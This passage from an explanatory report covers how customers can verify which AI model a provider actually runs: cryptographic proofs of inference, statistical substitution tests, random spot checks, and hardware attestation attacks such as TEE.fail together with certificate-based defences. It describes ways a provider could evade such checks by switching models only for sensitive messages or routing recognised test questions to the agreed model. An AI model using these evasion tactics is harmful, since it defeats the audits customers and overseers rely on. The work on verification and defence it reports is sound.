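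A hotel whose agent provably forgets each guest charges 50 euros on both days. Half of the guests buy both times, so the hotel earns an average of 0.5 × 100 = 50 euros per guest. This is more than it would earn if the agent remembered them, but the guests' average gain falls from 32.50 to 25 euros. A promise to forget customers may therefore protect their privacy but cost them money.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

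A model provider can also prove which model produced a reply without any special hardware. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then supplies with each reply a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced it from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

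A proof like this needs a calculation with only one right answer. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly with the software or with how many requests a chip handles together. One changed token can alter all the text after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The proof covers only this version, so the provider has to serve it to customers.

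Proofs now work for large models, but they still take far more computing than the replies themselves:

| System | Model | Cost of proving | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s per inference | 0.18 MB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 70–95 times ordinary running | About 19 MB |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, and 41–50 times ordinary running | About 141 MB |

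The zkLLM figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports the overhead of FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its inference takes less computation than it would for a model of the same size that uses all of them.

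At public prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. If an agent made 100 calls of that length to arrange a trip, proving them all would add $6.40 to the bill, which is affordable next to a 300-euro fee. Checking one proof takes 19 seconds on a single processor core.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when somebody has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choices made in producing it. Those choices depend on a number from the customer, so a provider cannot simply choose random numbers that produce the reply it prefers.

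FlashProve is a zero-knowledge system, so its proofs reveal nothing about a model's weights. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about them, and about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

The whole-number version of a model also differs slightly from the original. For Qwen2.5, the two versions had the same most likely token in 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But results from test bookings made with the original model would not transfer exactly, so the agency should test the version it can prove it is running.

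A provider could save money by proving only some replies, which the customer picks at random afterwards. If 2% of replies were proved, a provider that used the wrong model for 100 replies would have an 87% chance of being caught. If it switched models only for the one message that handles the passport, the chance would be 2%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* saves work by opening only sampled parts of a calculation. Preparing such a proof takes a few milliseconds, but sampling gives weaker assurance than a proof of the whole calculation.

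These proofs cover only the model, not the scaffold. They show which text the model produced from a given prompt, but not whether the agency's software then booked the hotel the text named.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Statistical tests take less computation but are less certain. In one method, TOPLOC, the provider supplies fingerprints of the model's internal values as it produces a reply. Anyone with the same weights can then run the model and check whether its values are close enough. Solberg points out that the result is approximate. The family could not do this with a closed model, but an auditor with access to the weights could.

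A customer who sees only the replies can compare them with the agreed model's known behaviour. Suppose that model answers "yes" to a certain question 60% of the time and a cheaper model answers "yes" 50% of the time. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the customer needs about 265 independent answers. If the agency uses the cheaper model for only half of its replies, the overall rate is 55%, and the customer needs about 1,055 answers.

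The customer must also know the agreed model's true rate, and the agency must not recognise the test questions, or it can send those to the agreed model and everything else to the cheaper one. Anthropic considers it unreliable to judge a model by its output alone.

### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

Attestation depends on the signing key inside the hardware staying secret. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can sometimes extract this key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked current Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. On fully updated Intel machines, they obtained keys that let them sign false reports for software running without protection. They could also pass off a report from another computer's Nvidia chip as their own.

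The chip makers do not plan to fix this in current products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

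The makers assume that a trustworthy company guards the machine, but many customers use this hardware because they do not trust whoever runs it. The family is in that position if the agency hosts the Airlock on a server in its own office, because the agency would have both the access needed to forge reports and a motive to do so. A large cloud company also has the access, but it has little to gain from a hotel commission.

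Guarding the building does not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors.

One response is to prove who manages the machine. In Sakurai's system, a company signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor in its data centres. The family checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. A forged report from the agency's own machine would fail this check, even if the agency had extracted that machine's key. The check takes about 5 milliseconds. The company can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers an attack.

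*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar scheme that Intel already supplies for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies. With any of these schemes, the family has to trust the company that runs the data centre as well as the company that made the processor.
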